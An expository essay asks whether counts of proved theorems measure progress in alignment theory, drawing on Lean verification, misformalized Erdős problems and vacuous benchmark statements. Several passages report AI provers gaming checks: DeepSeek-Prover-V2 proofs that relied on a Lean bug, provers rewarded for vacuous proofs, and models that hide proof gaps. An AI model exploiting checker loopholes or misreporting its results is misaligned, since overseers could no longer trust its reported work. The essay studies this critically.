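# Counting proved theorems as a measure of progress in AI alignment theory

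## What a checked proof establishes, and why alignment theory might count proofs

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Empirical alignment research instead involves training models and running experiments on them. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, calls the theoretical side "conceptual" and includes in it working out what to aim for and how to measure it.

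One branch of alignment theory, agent foundations, studies idealized reasoners and agents. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, have long worked on it. Other branches borrow from economics and computer science. Roth's graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, covers debate between AI systems as a means of oversight, the off-switch game (a model of when a machine would let a person turn it off), and Arrow's impossibility theorem, the result that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

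Much work in alignment theory yields theorems, and AI systems can now write computer-checked proofs in large numbers. This makes it easy to raise a theorem count, meaning the number of proved theorems or of papers containing them. Whether a higher count brings anyone closer to aligning a real AI system depends on the content of the theorems and on exactly what the computer has checked.

### An example: logical induction

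Ordinary probability theory deals well with uncertainty about the world, such as how a coin landed, but badly with uncertainty about what follows from facts a reasoner already knows. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The rules of probability require that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

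*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from MIRI, describes a reasoner without this defect. While a slow process lists proved theorems one by one, the reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises those probabilities day by day, trying to judge sentences accurately before the proofs appear. The paper treats the probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 50% means that anyone may buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The reasoner meets the "logical induction criterion" if no trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently) can earn unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited sum.

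For example, suppose the reasoner kept pricing shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as n grew. A trader could sell a share each time, pay out a dollar on about one digit in ten, and make unlimited profits. A reasoner that meets the criterion cannot lose money this way, so its price must settle near 10 cents, provided the digits are hard to predict. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that many other good properties follow from it. For instance, the reasoner's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

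They also called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing resources and does not select which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is.

The paper is hard to score by counting. Its table of contents lists proofs of more than 40 separately titled results, most of which follow from the one criterion. It would add one to a tally of papers but more than 40 to a tally of theorems, though the central idea is the same in both cases. The field also had no fixed target to measure progress against. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution, which is why researchers had fallen back on listing properties that a good reasoner should have.

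### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, down to the axioms. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and more than 700 contributors have since built Mathlib, its shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Until recently, people had to translate proofs into such a language by hand. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

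A Lean user first writes the formal statement, which is the theorem's claim in Lean's language, and then a proof of it. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. The manual describes increasingly strict ways to check validity. The user can list the axioms behind a proof, which exposes any step that the author skipped with the placeholder command "sorry". A separate program can replay the stored proof through the kernel. In the strictest procedure, someone writes the intended statement in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment and confirms that it proves that statement. The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with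 deliberately malicious ones, so they call for this sort of caution. Even the strictest procedure assumes that the trusted file contains no mistakes.

It also depends on the kernel having no bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI models became very good at finding bugs, which led to a short spike in 2026 in the number found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers. There are now 36, including Breitner's con-leche, which is itself formally verified. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A valid proof is thus about as secure as anything in mathematics, and Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

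Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement says what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives this example: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. This mistake does little harm, because no proof of a false statement will pass. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than the author intended is worse, because the proof can then pass without any warning from the kernel. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that a user can name any complicated formula "TheRiemannHypothesis". It asks that a Lean expert confirm that the statement matches the claim whenever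 Mathlib does not already contain the statement.

Checking what a formal theorem states can take a lot of reading. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. According to Xena, no human is known to claim to have checked the hardest of these definitions. Sometimes the formal theorem is not the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem at all. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a tally of "papers with Lean proofs" would still have included those papers.

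Checking that a formal statement means what it is supposed to mean is harder in alignment theory than in number theory. Fermat's Last Theorem has meant the same thing for centuries, and a competent reader can quickly spot a formal statement that gets it wrong. Alignment researchers often still disagree about what "agent", "deception" or "corrigible" (willing to accept correction) should mean, and when they do, a reader has no agreed meaning to check the formal statement against.

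### From a valid proof to a safety decision

For a new theorem to matter to alignment, five things have to hold.

1. The proof is valid.
2. The formal statement says what its author meant. If it does not, it is a misformalization. An extreme case is the vacuous statement, which is true whatever the mathematics is, for example because its assumptions contradict each other.
3. The result is new. A redundant theorem is correct but follows in a few lines from one already known.
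4. The assumptions fit real AI systems closely enough.
5. The conclusion affects a decision about safety, such as whether to release a model or how to train it.

A proof assistant checks whether the proof is valid and nothing else on this list. Comparator helps a little with checking what the statement means, but only by matching the statement to a version that a person has already vouched for.

Garrabrant and colleagues contributed the logical induction criterion and the algorithm, though most of the properties they wanted had been in the literature for decades. The relevance of their theorems, meaning how much they change what people should believe or do about aligning real AI systems, is a separate question from their truth and a harder one to answer. The theorems describe a reasoner with unlimited time to improve, while developers train and run real systems on budgets. Companies also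 increasingly defend a release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular AI system is safe enough for a particular use. It is hard to see where the logical induction criterion would appear in one. The paper could still be valuable, since basic research can pay off through later work that nobody foresaw.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by experienced users of Lean, makes a similar point about mathematics, arguing that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. When the company Math, Inc. produced AI-written code for a theorem on packing spheres in higher dimensions, the team already working on the 8-dimensional case found it easier to discard the code than to clean it up. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so certifying it added almost nothing. Avigad and colleagues accept that certification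 can matter a great deal in other cases. People could barely follow the written proof for OpenAI's solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and the Lean version removed the doubt.

### Why anyone would count

A theorem count is a proxy, a quantity people measure in place of the thing they care about. Proxies are often reasonable. For example, a hospital that cannot measure its patients' health directly might track how many come back within a month. But under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people or systems are rewarded for improving it. The hospital can improve its figure by turning returning patients away.

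Counting proofs is an appealing way to measure progress because experts can agree on whether a proof succeeds more reliably than they can judge much other alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that the alignment researcher Jan Leike drew in 2024. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer; proving a mathematical result is one of the paper's examples. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Drawing out what a research paper implies is fuzzy, and so is judging whether a theorem bears on alignment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that because so much of alignment research is fuzzy, automating it could produce persuasive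 but wrong assessments of safety.

A reviewer of theory papers can tell quickly and confidently whether a result is proved, but judging whether it helps is slower and leads to disputes with colleagues. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, is most hopeful about work that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods. People evaluate conceptual work mainly by thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak method, and researchers already disagree about which existing alignment work is good. A number that everyone can agree on is appealing in such a field.

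### The case for theorems

People who defend theorems as a route to safety start from the limits of testing. An experiment on today's model gives little evidence about a much more capable successor, or about a situation unlike any in the test. A theorem applies wherever its assumptions hold. In principle, a proof could therefore provide a guarantee that no finite set of experiments can, one that holds as a system grows, for systems that developers derive from it, and against an adversary searching for an exception.

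The most direct objection to counting theorems is that nobody yet knows which ones to prove, and that formulating the right one is probably harder than proving it. Experience in pure mathematics gives this some support. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a theorem that ranks second among the author's own results and took only a few pages of routine argument once the preliminary definitions were right. A theorem count doesn't measure the work of choosing definitions, so if the objection is sound, a rising count mostly reflects progress on the easier part of the work.

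Critics also doubt the assumptions behind the proofs. One critic imagines a team that proves its training process will yield a safe system, using equations in which the model changes smoothly. Real training moves in small discrete steps, and one of them eventually carries the model over a ridge that the smooth path would not cross. The resulting system is dangerous even though the proof contains no errors. Defenders answer that this is a poor way to prove theorems, and that researchers should start from weak assumptions, test them against real systems, and build up from there. They note that the theory of algorithms also idealizes computers, and that its results apply to actual machines with minor adjustments. The comparison is partly fair, but computer scientists had settled what a computation is before they built on it, and alignment theorists have no equally settled account of what they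 want an AI system to do.

The most urgent version of the optimistic case is *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, which an undergraduate posted online in late December 2024. The post argued that AI would speed up alignment theory before any other kind of alignment research, although many people in AI safety assumed that theory was too slow to matter if powerful AI was near. Lean gives an AI system in training a clear signal of success, so the author expected mathematical ability to improve faster than most other abilities. For a time, researchers would have AI that was excellent at solving problems but still poor at long-range planning. The author thought the community had two or three months to prepare, and urged it to write formal definitions of its basic concepts and compile 100 to 1,000 questions per researcher. The author also insisted that every theoretical result be formally verified,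 arguing that models that cannot finish a proof tend to hide the gap.

The forecast about ability was right but early, since Hales dates practical machine translation of proofs into Lean to 2026. The preparation went less well. In a comment, the author reported that Lean users had not yet formalized most of the necessary objects, including Nash equilibria and much of computational complexity theory, and that the project to supply them had grown too big for one student. By autumn 2026, funded teams could use AI agents to do some of that work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that the safety startup Resolution spent about a week and an estimated $135,000 formalizing the resolution of singularities, an established theorem in geometry that underlies one mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. A researcher and several agents drew up a 112-page plan, and the agents then wrote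 some 600,000 lines of Lean. A count of new theorems would leave this work out, but Resolution values it because its researchers can now use the library to automate further work on the learning theory.

The post also gives a reason against counting proofs, whether or not its author intended to. If posing problems replaces solving them as the bottleneck, the number of solutions mostly reflects how many questions people submitted.

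Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues write at length about how to judge alignment research, but neither report any funder or research group that officially uses theorem counts. The worry is about informal rewards, such as the attention a large batch of verified results attracts, and about the automated research that is now beginning. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten known faults in a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), by raising scores on public safety benchmarks. The best of the agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against. So optimizing a proxy can work, at least where a second, independent measurement can show whether the improvement is real. It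 is hard to say what that second measurement would be for theorems, and a developer who wanted agents to do alignment theory at scale would be tempted to score them on the part of the work that Lean can already check.

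## Erdős problems solved as written but not as intended

Mathematicians already have some experience of counting AI solutions to a long list of problems. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of questions, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to collect them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the site listed 1,179 problems and classed 483 as solved. Each problem has a number and a label, so a tally is easy to keep. But "open" means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5 had found existing published solutions to ten "open" problems.

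### Problem 124

In late November 2025 Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved Problem 124 in Lean without human help. The problem asks which whole numbers people can build by adding powers. Choose some bases d₁ < d₂ < … < dᵣ, all at least 3, such that

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the given bases, where each base can contribute any number of distinct powers, including none. Two versions of the question differ in which powers they allow.

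- In the easier version, the powers of each base d start from d⁰ = 1, so the choices are 1, d, d² and so on.
- In the harder version, they start from dᵏ for some fixed k ≥ 1, so the number 1 is not available. The bases must also have no common factor greater than 1. Without that condition the answer would be no, since even bases, for example, would give only even sums.

Aristotle proved the easier version. *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in Google DeepMind's library of formal statements, attributes the harder version to *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996), abbreviated BEGL96.

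The bases 3, 4 and 7 show how much the number 1 helps. They meet the condition exactly, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In the easier version each base supplies its own 1, so the available numbers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, ... Brown's criterion, a standard result, says that if such a list starts with 1 and each later number is at most one more than the total of all the numbers before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of numbers on the list. Here the total before 3 is 3, the total before 16 is 26, and the total before 49 is 69, so the criterion holds comfortably.

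Brown's criterion holds for any allowed bases. Suppose the next number on the list is x. For each base d, the powers already listed are 1, d, …, dᵐ⁻¹, which add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1). The next power, dᵐ, is at least x because x is the smallest number left, so each base has contributed at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition on the bases, these contributions add up to at least x − 1, as Brown's criterion requires. The easier version therefore has a one-paragraph proof, which covers every positive whole number and not just the large ones.

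In the harder version with k = 1, the same bases give the powers 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. No combination of these makes 5, 6, 8 or even 48. Removing the three 1s lowers every running total by 3, so the argument guarantees a running total of only x − 4 where it needs x − 1. A solver has to show that the gaps eventually stop for every allowed set of bases and every k, and Brown's criterion is no longer enough to prove this.

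On the day the news spread, Nguyễn (2025) asked on a forum for Lean users whether the result was a big deal (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, replied that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm that the formal statement was right, and someone had to check that no solution had already been published.

Bloom then explained where the condition had gone missing. The harder question, which includes it, appears in the 1996 paper, but in 1997 Erdős alone posed the easier version in two fairly obscure problem collections. Erdős may have miswritten the problem there, though Bloom called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper does not mention the short argument, so its four authors may also have overlooked it. Either way, Aristotle had correctly proved something that Erdős had asked in print. The condition had been missing from the printed problem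 for 28 years, so a tool such as comparator, which matches a proof to a trusted statement, would not have caught the omission.

Bloom judged the solved problem to be at the level of a mathematics competition and thought it might well have appeared in one. Although the problem had been open for decades, Bloom doubted that people had thought seriously about it, and had just written it on the site and moved on. The easier version is still a real theorem, unlike a vacuous statement, which takes no mathematics to prove. Joseph Myers, another participant in Nguyễn's thread, concluded that there is no clean division between solved and unsolved problems. Some "unsolved" problems have a forgotten solution, some follow almost immediately from a known result, and some are much easier as literally stated than as intended.

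In May 2026 Google DeepMind still credited nobody with solving the harder version. AI systems have solved many Erdős problems since then, so that may have changed.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

A larger study suggests that Problem 124 was not unusual. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the website then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, not Lean, and used a built-in verifier to discard the ones that looked wrong, leaving 212. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly reviewed these and passed 27 candidates to a smaller group of specialists. When the specialists could not tell whether a correct answer was new, they asked outside experts.

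The team set aside 12 answers as ambiguous and graded the other 200 by two standards. A technically correct answer is mathematically valid under some reading of the problem. A meaningfully correct answer also addresses the question Erdős intended, either with a new argument or by pointing to a published one.

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
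| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Both technically and meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) did not answer the intended question. Counting all 63 would therefore overstate the number of meaningful answers nearly fivefold, and the number of new results by even more. For five of the 13 meaningful answers, Aletheia had found a solution in the literature, and for three more it had produced an argument that the team later found in print. That leaves five new results, three of which settle only part of a problem. The team had at one point counted nine. Its specialists judged that none of the five would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

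The 79% figure partly reflects how the team ran the experiment. The most common cause of misreadings was that the team had not given Aletheia the website's definitions, so it often used another accepted meaning of a technical term. "Convolution", for instance, can refer to two operations. Supplying the definitions would presumably have prevented many of these misreadings. In other cases, the website's version of a problem contained a copying error, or Erdős had left something out.

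The share of correct answers that address an unintended question also depends on how hard the intended problems are. Aletheia correctly answered an unintended question for only 50 of the 700 problems, or about 7%. These made up most of its correct answers because it could solve so few problems as intended, whereas a misreading often made a problem trivial. If a stronger system made the same 50 misreadings but also solved 200 problems as intended, only 20% of its correct answers would be to unintended questions. A raw count is therefore least reliable when most of the intended problems are too hard for the solver, which may well be the case in alignment theory.

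A suspiciously easy proof, like that of Problem 124, is a warning that the problem may be misstated. There was no such warning for Problem 75, which Feng and colleagues discuss in an appendix. It concerns infinite graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that no two joined points share a colour. An independent set is a set of points with no lines between them. The problem is to find a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, whose finite pieces all have large independent sets. Specifically, for every ε > 0, each piece with n points must contain an independent set of more than n¹⁻ᵋ points once n is large enough.

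Aletheia showed that such a graph exists using a theorem Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any piece with n points needs at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. When a piece is coloured with that many colours, the points with the most common colour form an independent set of at least n/(log₂ log₂ n + 3) points, which is more than n¹⁻ᵋ for large n.

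The proof is correct and the problem is not trivial, but outside experts then told the team that Erdős had meant a different problem. The website had accurately copied the wording from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but that wording was flawed, and Erdős had stated the problem correctly in two other papers. Meanwhile, a second Google model had proved a stronger form of the problem, with some repairs by the team. The correct wording of that form requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, and the model's graph has more.

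Because of this experience, Feng and colleagues want an expert involved even when a proof has passed a formal check. Many problem statements in the database are flawed when read literally, so an expert has to read the argument and decide whether it addresses what Erdős meant. They add that non-mathematicians or a proof checker can establish that a solution is correct, but only expert mathematicians can say how much it matters.

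### Choosing the statements in advance

An expert can also settle on the right statements before any AI system attempts them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark built this way for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Bloom had previously criticized people for using the whole website as a benchmark, because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. For this benchmark, Bloom went through the 652 problems that were open in August 2026 and chose 65 whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found them. The benchmark turns these into 68 formal statements.

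Fifty of the statements come from Formal Conjectures, the Google DeepMind library that also contains Problem 124. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom compared each one with the original problem. When a problem was unclear or had several versions, Bloom picked the version that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. That rule would presumably have excluded the easier form of Problem 124. Bloom also tried to choose problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another. This limits the double counting that occurs when many theorems follow from one idea, as in the logical induction paper. However, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and a single insight could conceivably settle all seven.

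Adamczewski and Bloom also describe an earlier project that had no such selection. Its agent attempted all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures and resolved nine. The nine statements belong to seven problems, and the agent unambiguously solved four of these. The website also marks a fifth as solved, although part of the answer depends on the definition of "density". The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open. The agent settled only some parts or a variant of the last two problems, and both remain open. The same run could therefore count as nine, seven, five or four successes.

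To score on the new benchmark, a model must prove either the formal statement or its negation, and comparator checks the result. Allowing the negation keeps false conjectures fair as tasks, but it also makes mistakes in the statements more serious, because a model could earn a point by disproving a faulty statement like the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem in the previous section.

Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the 18 new statements may contain errors because its team are not Lean experts, and says it is seeking more expert review. It does not explain there how a faulty statement would affect a model's score. According to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI dealt with faulty problems in an older set of benchmarks in June 2026 by correcting 135 and removing 12, and the first version remains available for comparison.

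In the first official run, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in extra attempts with larger budgets, including Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". By 29 October 2026, solvers inside and outside the organisation had brought the total to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page. These 17 solutions are more informative than 17 from the whole website would be, because Bloom had judged the problems important before anyone knew which would be solved. Bloom has also written informal explanations of the first five solutions, so mathematicians have a chance to notice if any of them exploits a quirk in the problem's statement.

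### Using loopholes to repair statements

Solutions to the wrong question can still be useful because they show which statements need repair. Google DeepMind now lists the two versions of Problem 124 as separate theorems. They look almost identical in Lean, except that the harder one has a k where the easier one has a 0 and adds the condition on common factors. Feng and colleagues plan to propose revised wording for the problems that led to their 50 unintended answers. One participant in Nguyễn's thread argued that Aristotle had undeniably done something useful, because a larger share of the problems left on the list were interesting.

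Mathematicians repaired statements in this way long before AI systems were involved. In *On certain positive integer sequences*, a survey based on a 2003 talk, Melfi gave a counterexample to a conjecture by the four BEGL96 authors and argued for an amended version. Google DeepMind's page on Problem 124 includes a construction by Melfi that allows infinitely many bases. It reaches every sufficiently large number even though the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1) can be made as small as one likes.

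This is a good argument for publishing such proofs, but not for counting them as solved problems. If the intended question is still open afterwards, someone has only corrected a statement. Myers suggested recording the difference by testing an AI system on everything in Formal Conjectures as of a fixed date and reporting its successes, its failures and the faulty statements it exposed. Such a report would give credit for finding loopholes without inflating the number of solutions.

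The repair also depends on someone knowing what the statement should have been. For Problems 75 and 124, Erdős had published the intended version elsewhere. A researcher who writes the first formal definition of "corrigible" has no earlier version to consult. A loophole could be especially informative here, because a proof that some obviously unsafe design meets the definition would show that the definition is wrong, but someone would have to read the proof closely enough to notice. The longest and hardest part of Feng and colleagues' project was working out whether correct answers were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem.

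## Formal statements that can be proved without doing the mathematics

A vacuous statement can be proved without even the short argument that the easier version of Erdős Problem 124 needed. Lean accepts the proof and a theorem count rises by one, but the proof contains no information about the problem the statement was supposed to express.

### A word with period zero

CombiBench is a set of 100 combinatorics problems for testing AI provers, each written in both English and Lean. One of them, problem C6 from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, concerns an infinite word W that repeats the same block of a's and b's forever. The minimal period N is the length of the shortest such block. A finite word U is "ubiquitous" if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in W. The problem is to prove that if N > 2ⁿ for a positive whole number n, then at least n nonempty words are ubiquitous.

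For example, the word …abbabbabb… has minimal period 3, which is more than 2¹, so it should have at least one ubiquitous word. The single letter b is one, since ba, bb and ab all appear. Proving the claim for every W and every n takes considerable work.

An early Lean version of C6 assumed that 2ⁿ < N, that W has period N, and that no smaller number is a period of W. It expressed the last assumption like this:

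```lean
hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N'
```

This line means that, for every natural number N′ less than N, W does not have period N′. In Lean, W has period c if W(z + c) = W(z) at every position z. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* how a prover can exploit the line with the following proof.

1. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2, so N is at least 3. In particular, 0 is less than N.
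2. The assumption above therefore applies to N′ = 0, and implies that W does not have period 0.
3. But W(z + 0) = W(z) for every z, so every word has period 0.
4. The assumptions contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, including the one about ubiquitous words.

The proof takes about ten lines of Lean and uses nothing about ubiquitous words. The same proof would work if the problem asked for a million of them. No word satisfies the assumptions, not even …abbabbabb…, so the theorem is vacuously true. Requiring 0 < N′ < N fixes this, and the current version of CombiBench no longer has the fault.

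Zero also caused the error in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier, but there it made the statement false, so no proof could pass. In C6, zero makes an assumption impossible to satisfy. Another statement that Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss requires a list of numbers to increase strictly and to end on the number it started with.

### Questions that answer themselves

A statement can also be vacuous without any contradiction. Many mathematical problems are questions, but a Lean theorem has to assert something, so someone who translates a question without knowing the answer may write an assertion that covers every possible answer. *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples, slightly shortened here. The first translates "Is there an integer n such that n² + 1 = 0?"

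```lean
theorem polar : (∃ n : ℤ, n^2 + 1 = 0) ∨ ¬(∃ n : ℤ, n^2 + 1 = 0) :=
  Classical.em _
```

The theorem is that such an integer either exists or does not exist. `Classical.em` is Lean's name for the law of excluded middle, which makes "P or not P" true for any P. The proof doesn't show which of the two is true, and the same line would prove the corresponding statement for any other yes-or-no question.

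The other example translates "Determine all real numbers x such that x² − 4 = 0."

```lean
theorem roots : ∃ S : Set ℝ, ∀ x, x ∈ S ↔ x^2 - 4 = 0 :=
  ⟨{x | x^2 - 4 = 0}, fun _ => Iff.rfl⟩
```

Suppose a theorem asserts that some set S contains exactly the solutions of x² − 4 = 0. The proof can define S as "the set of all x such that x² − 4 = 0", which restates the question without finding the solutions, 2 and −2. Alignment theory has many questions of this form. If a researcher asked which agents never resist being switched off, a prover could answer "the set of agents that never resist being switched off" and receive full credit.

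Hirtz and colleagues suggest asking for a list instead of a set. In Lean, any property defines a set, including the one in the question, but a prover has to build a list from its members, so it would have to produce 2 and −2. This works only when there are finitely many solutions. The translator could instead put the answer into the statement, but then someone has to know it. When Hirtz and colleagues had a model translate competition questions in one step without solutions, it wrote its own guess into about 71% of the statements. Their system, which splits the translation into stages and forbids guessing, reduced this to 2.7%.

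Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAN-GAP*, met the same difficulty while translating exercises from a graduate algebra textbook. One exercise asks for the order (the smallest number of copies that add up to 0) of each element of the integers modulo 12. They left blanks for the twelve answers, then realised that a solver could fill each blank with Lean's own expression for "the order of this element" instead of a number. They wrote a separate script to check that submitted answers have the right form.

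### Bugs in Lean

Lean works as intended in all of these examples. A bug in Lean causes a different failure, in which the statement may be fine but Lean accepts an invalid proof. In August and September 2026, bugs let through an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture and an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Collatz conjecture is that you can start from any positive whole number, repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and always eventually reach 1.

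Lean's developers patched the bugs. A patch protects every statement at once, and anyone can rerun old proofs in the corrected version or an independent checker to see which fail. Neither step would have helped with C6, because every correct checker must accept that proof. Someone had to notice the fault in the statement and rewrite it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an older bug that an AI prover had already used. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a command called `apply?` could leave a hidden gap in a proof. If a certain other error followed, Lean dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel or printing a warning. At least three proofs by the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect any prover trained by rewarding accepted proofs to find such loopholes. That training would reward a prover just as much for proving a vacuous statement,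 which involves no bug to patch.

### How common the faults are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,300 statements from 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. Most of these concern risky arithmetic, such as division by a number that might be 0 (Lean counts 2/0 as 0). Only 398 came with machine-checkable evidence of a serious fault. Half of the 398 are axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom assumes a claim, so a solver can cite it instead of proving the claim. Another 79 are counterexamples, which show that a statement is false. The remaining 120 or so cover all other faults, including vacuous statements.

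Dividing 398 by 10,300 would not give a meaningful error rate, because many of the versions are copies of one another. The benchmark miniF2F alone appears seven times. The checks also miss any contradiction that Lean's automatic tactics cannot find.

Faulty formal statements can also lower a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, many faulty statements were weaker than the textbook exercises they were meant to formalize, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores. Because the two effects can partly cancel, a plausible total doesn't show that the statements are sound.

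Lee and colleagues measured how often AI translators write empty statements. They gave five models all 1,966 exercises from the algebra textbook and searched the output for 11 suspicious patterns. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, also rated each file. The table gives the number of times three of the patterns appeared, the share of theorems and definitions that matched any of the 11, and the share of files that the judge rated vacuous.

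| Model | Conclusion is just "True" | Empty existence claim | Concept defined as "True" | Any of the 11 patterns | Vacuous, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 | 54 | 14 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 0 | 66 | 0 | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5 | 27 | 0 | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 85 | 2 | 0 | 4.6% | 20.2% |

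An empty existence claim asserts that something exists without requiring anything of it. The "P or not P" pattern turned up only once, in GPT-5's output. GPT-5 also defined a concept as "True" 14 times, which is easy to miss because the theorem itself can look substantial. If a file defined "aligned" as a property that holds of everything, a prover could derive any number of theorems concluding that a system is aligned, and a reader would have to read the definition to see that they are worthless.

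These rates are low, but as with the misread Erdős problems, even a few faulty statements can distort a count when most of the sound ones are too hard for the prover. If 2% of 1,000 statements are vacuous and a prover proves all 20 of those but only 30 of the rest, 40% of its theorems are vacuous. The pattern search would also have missed the faulty version of C6, because none of its 11 patterns covers contradictory assumptions.

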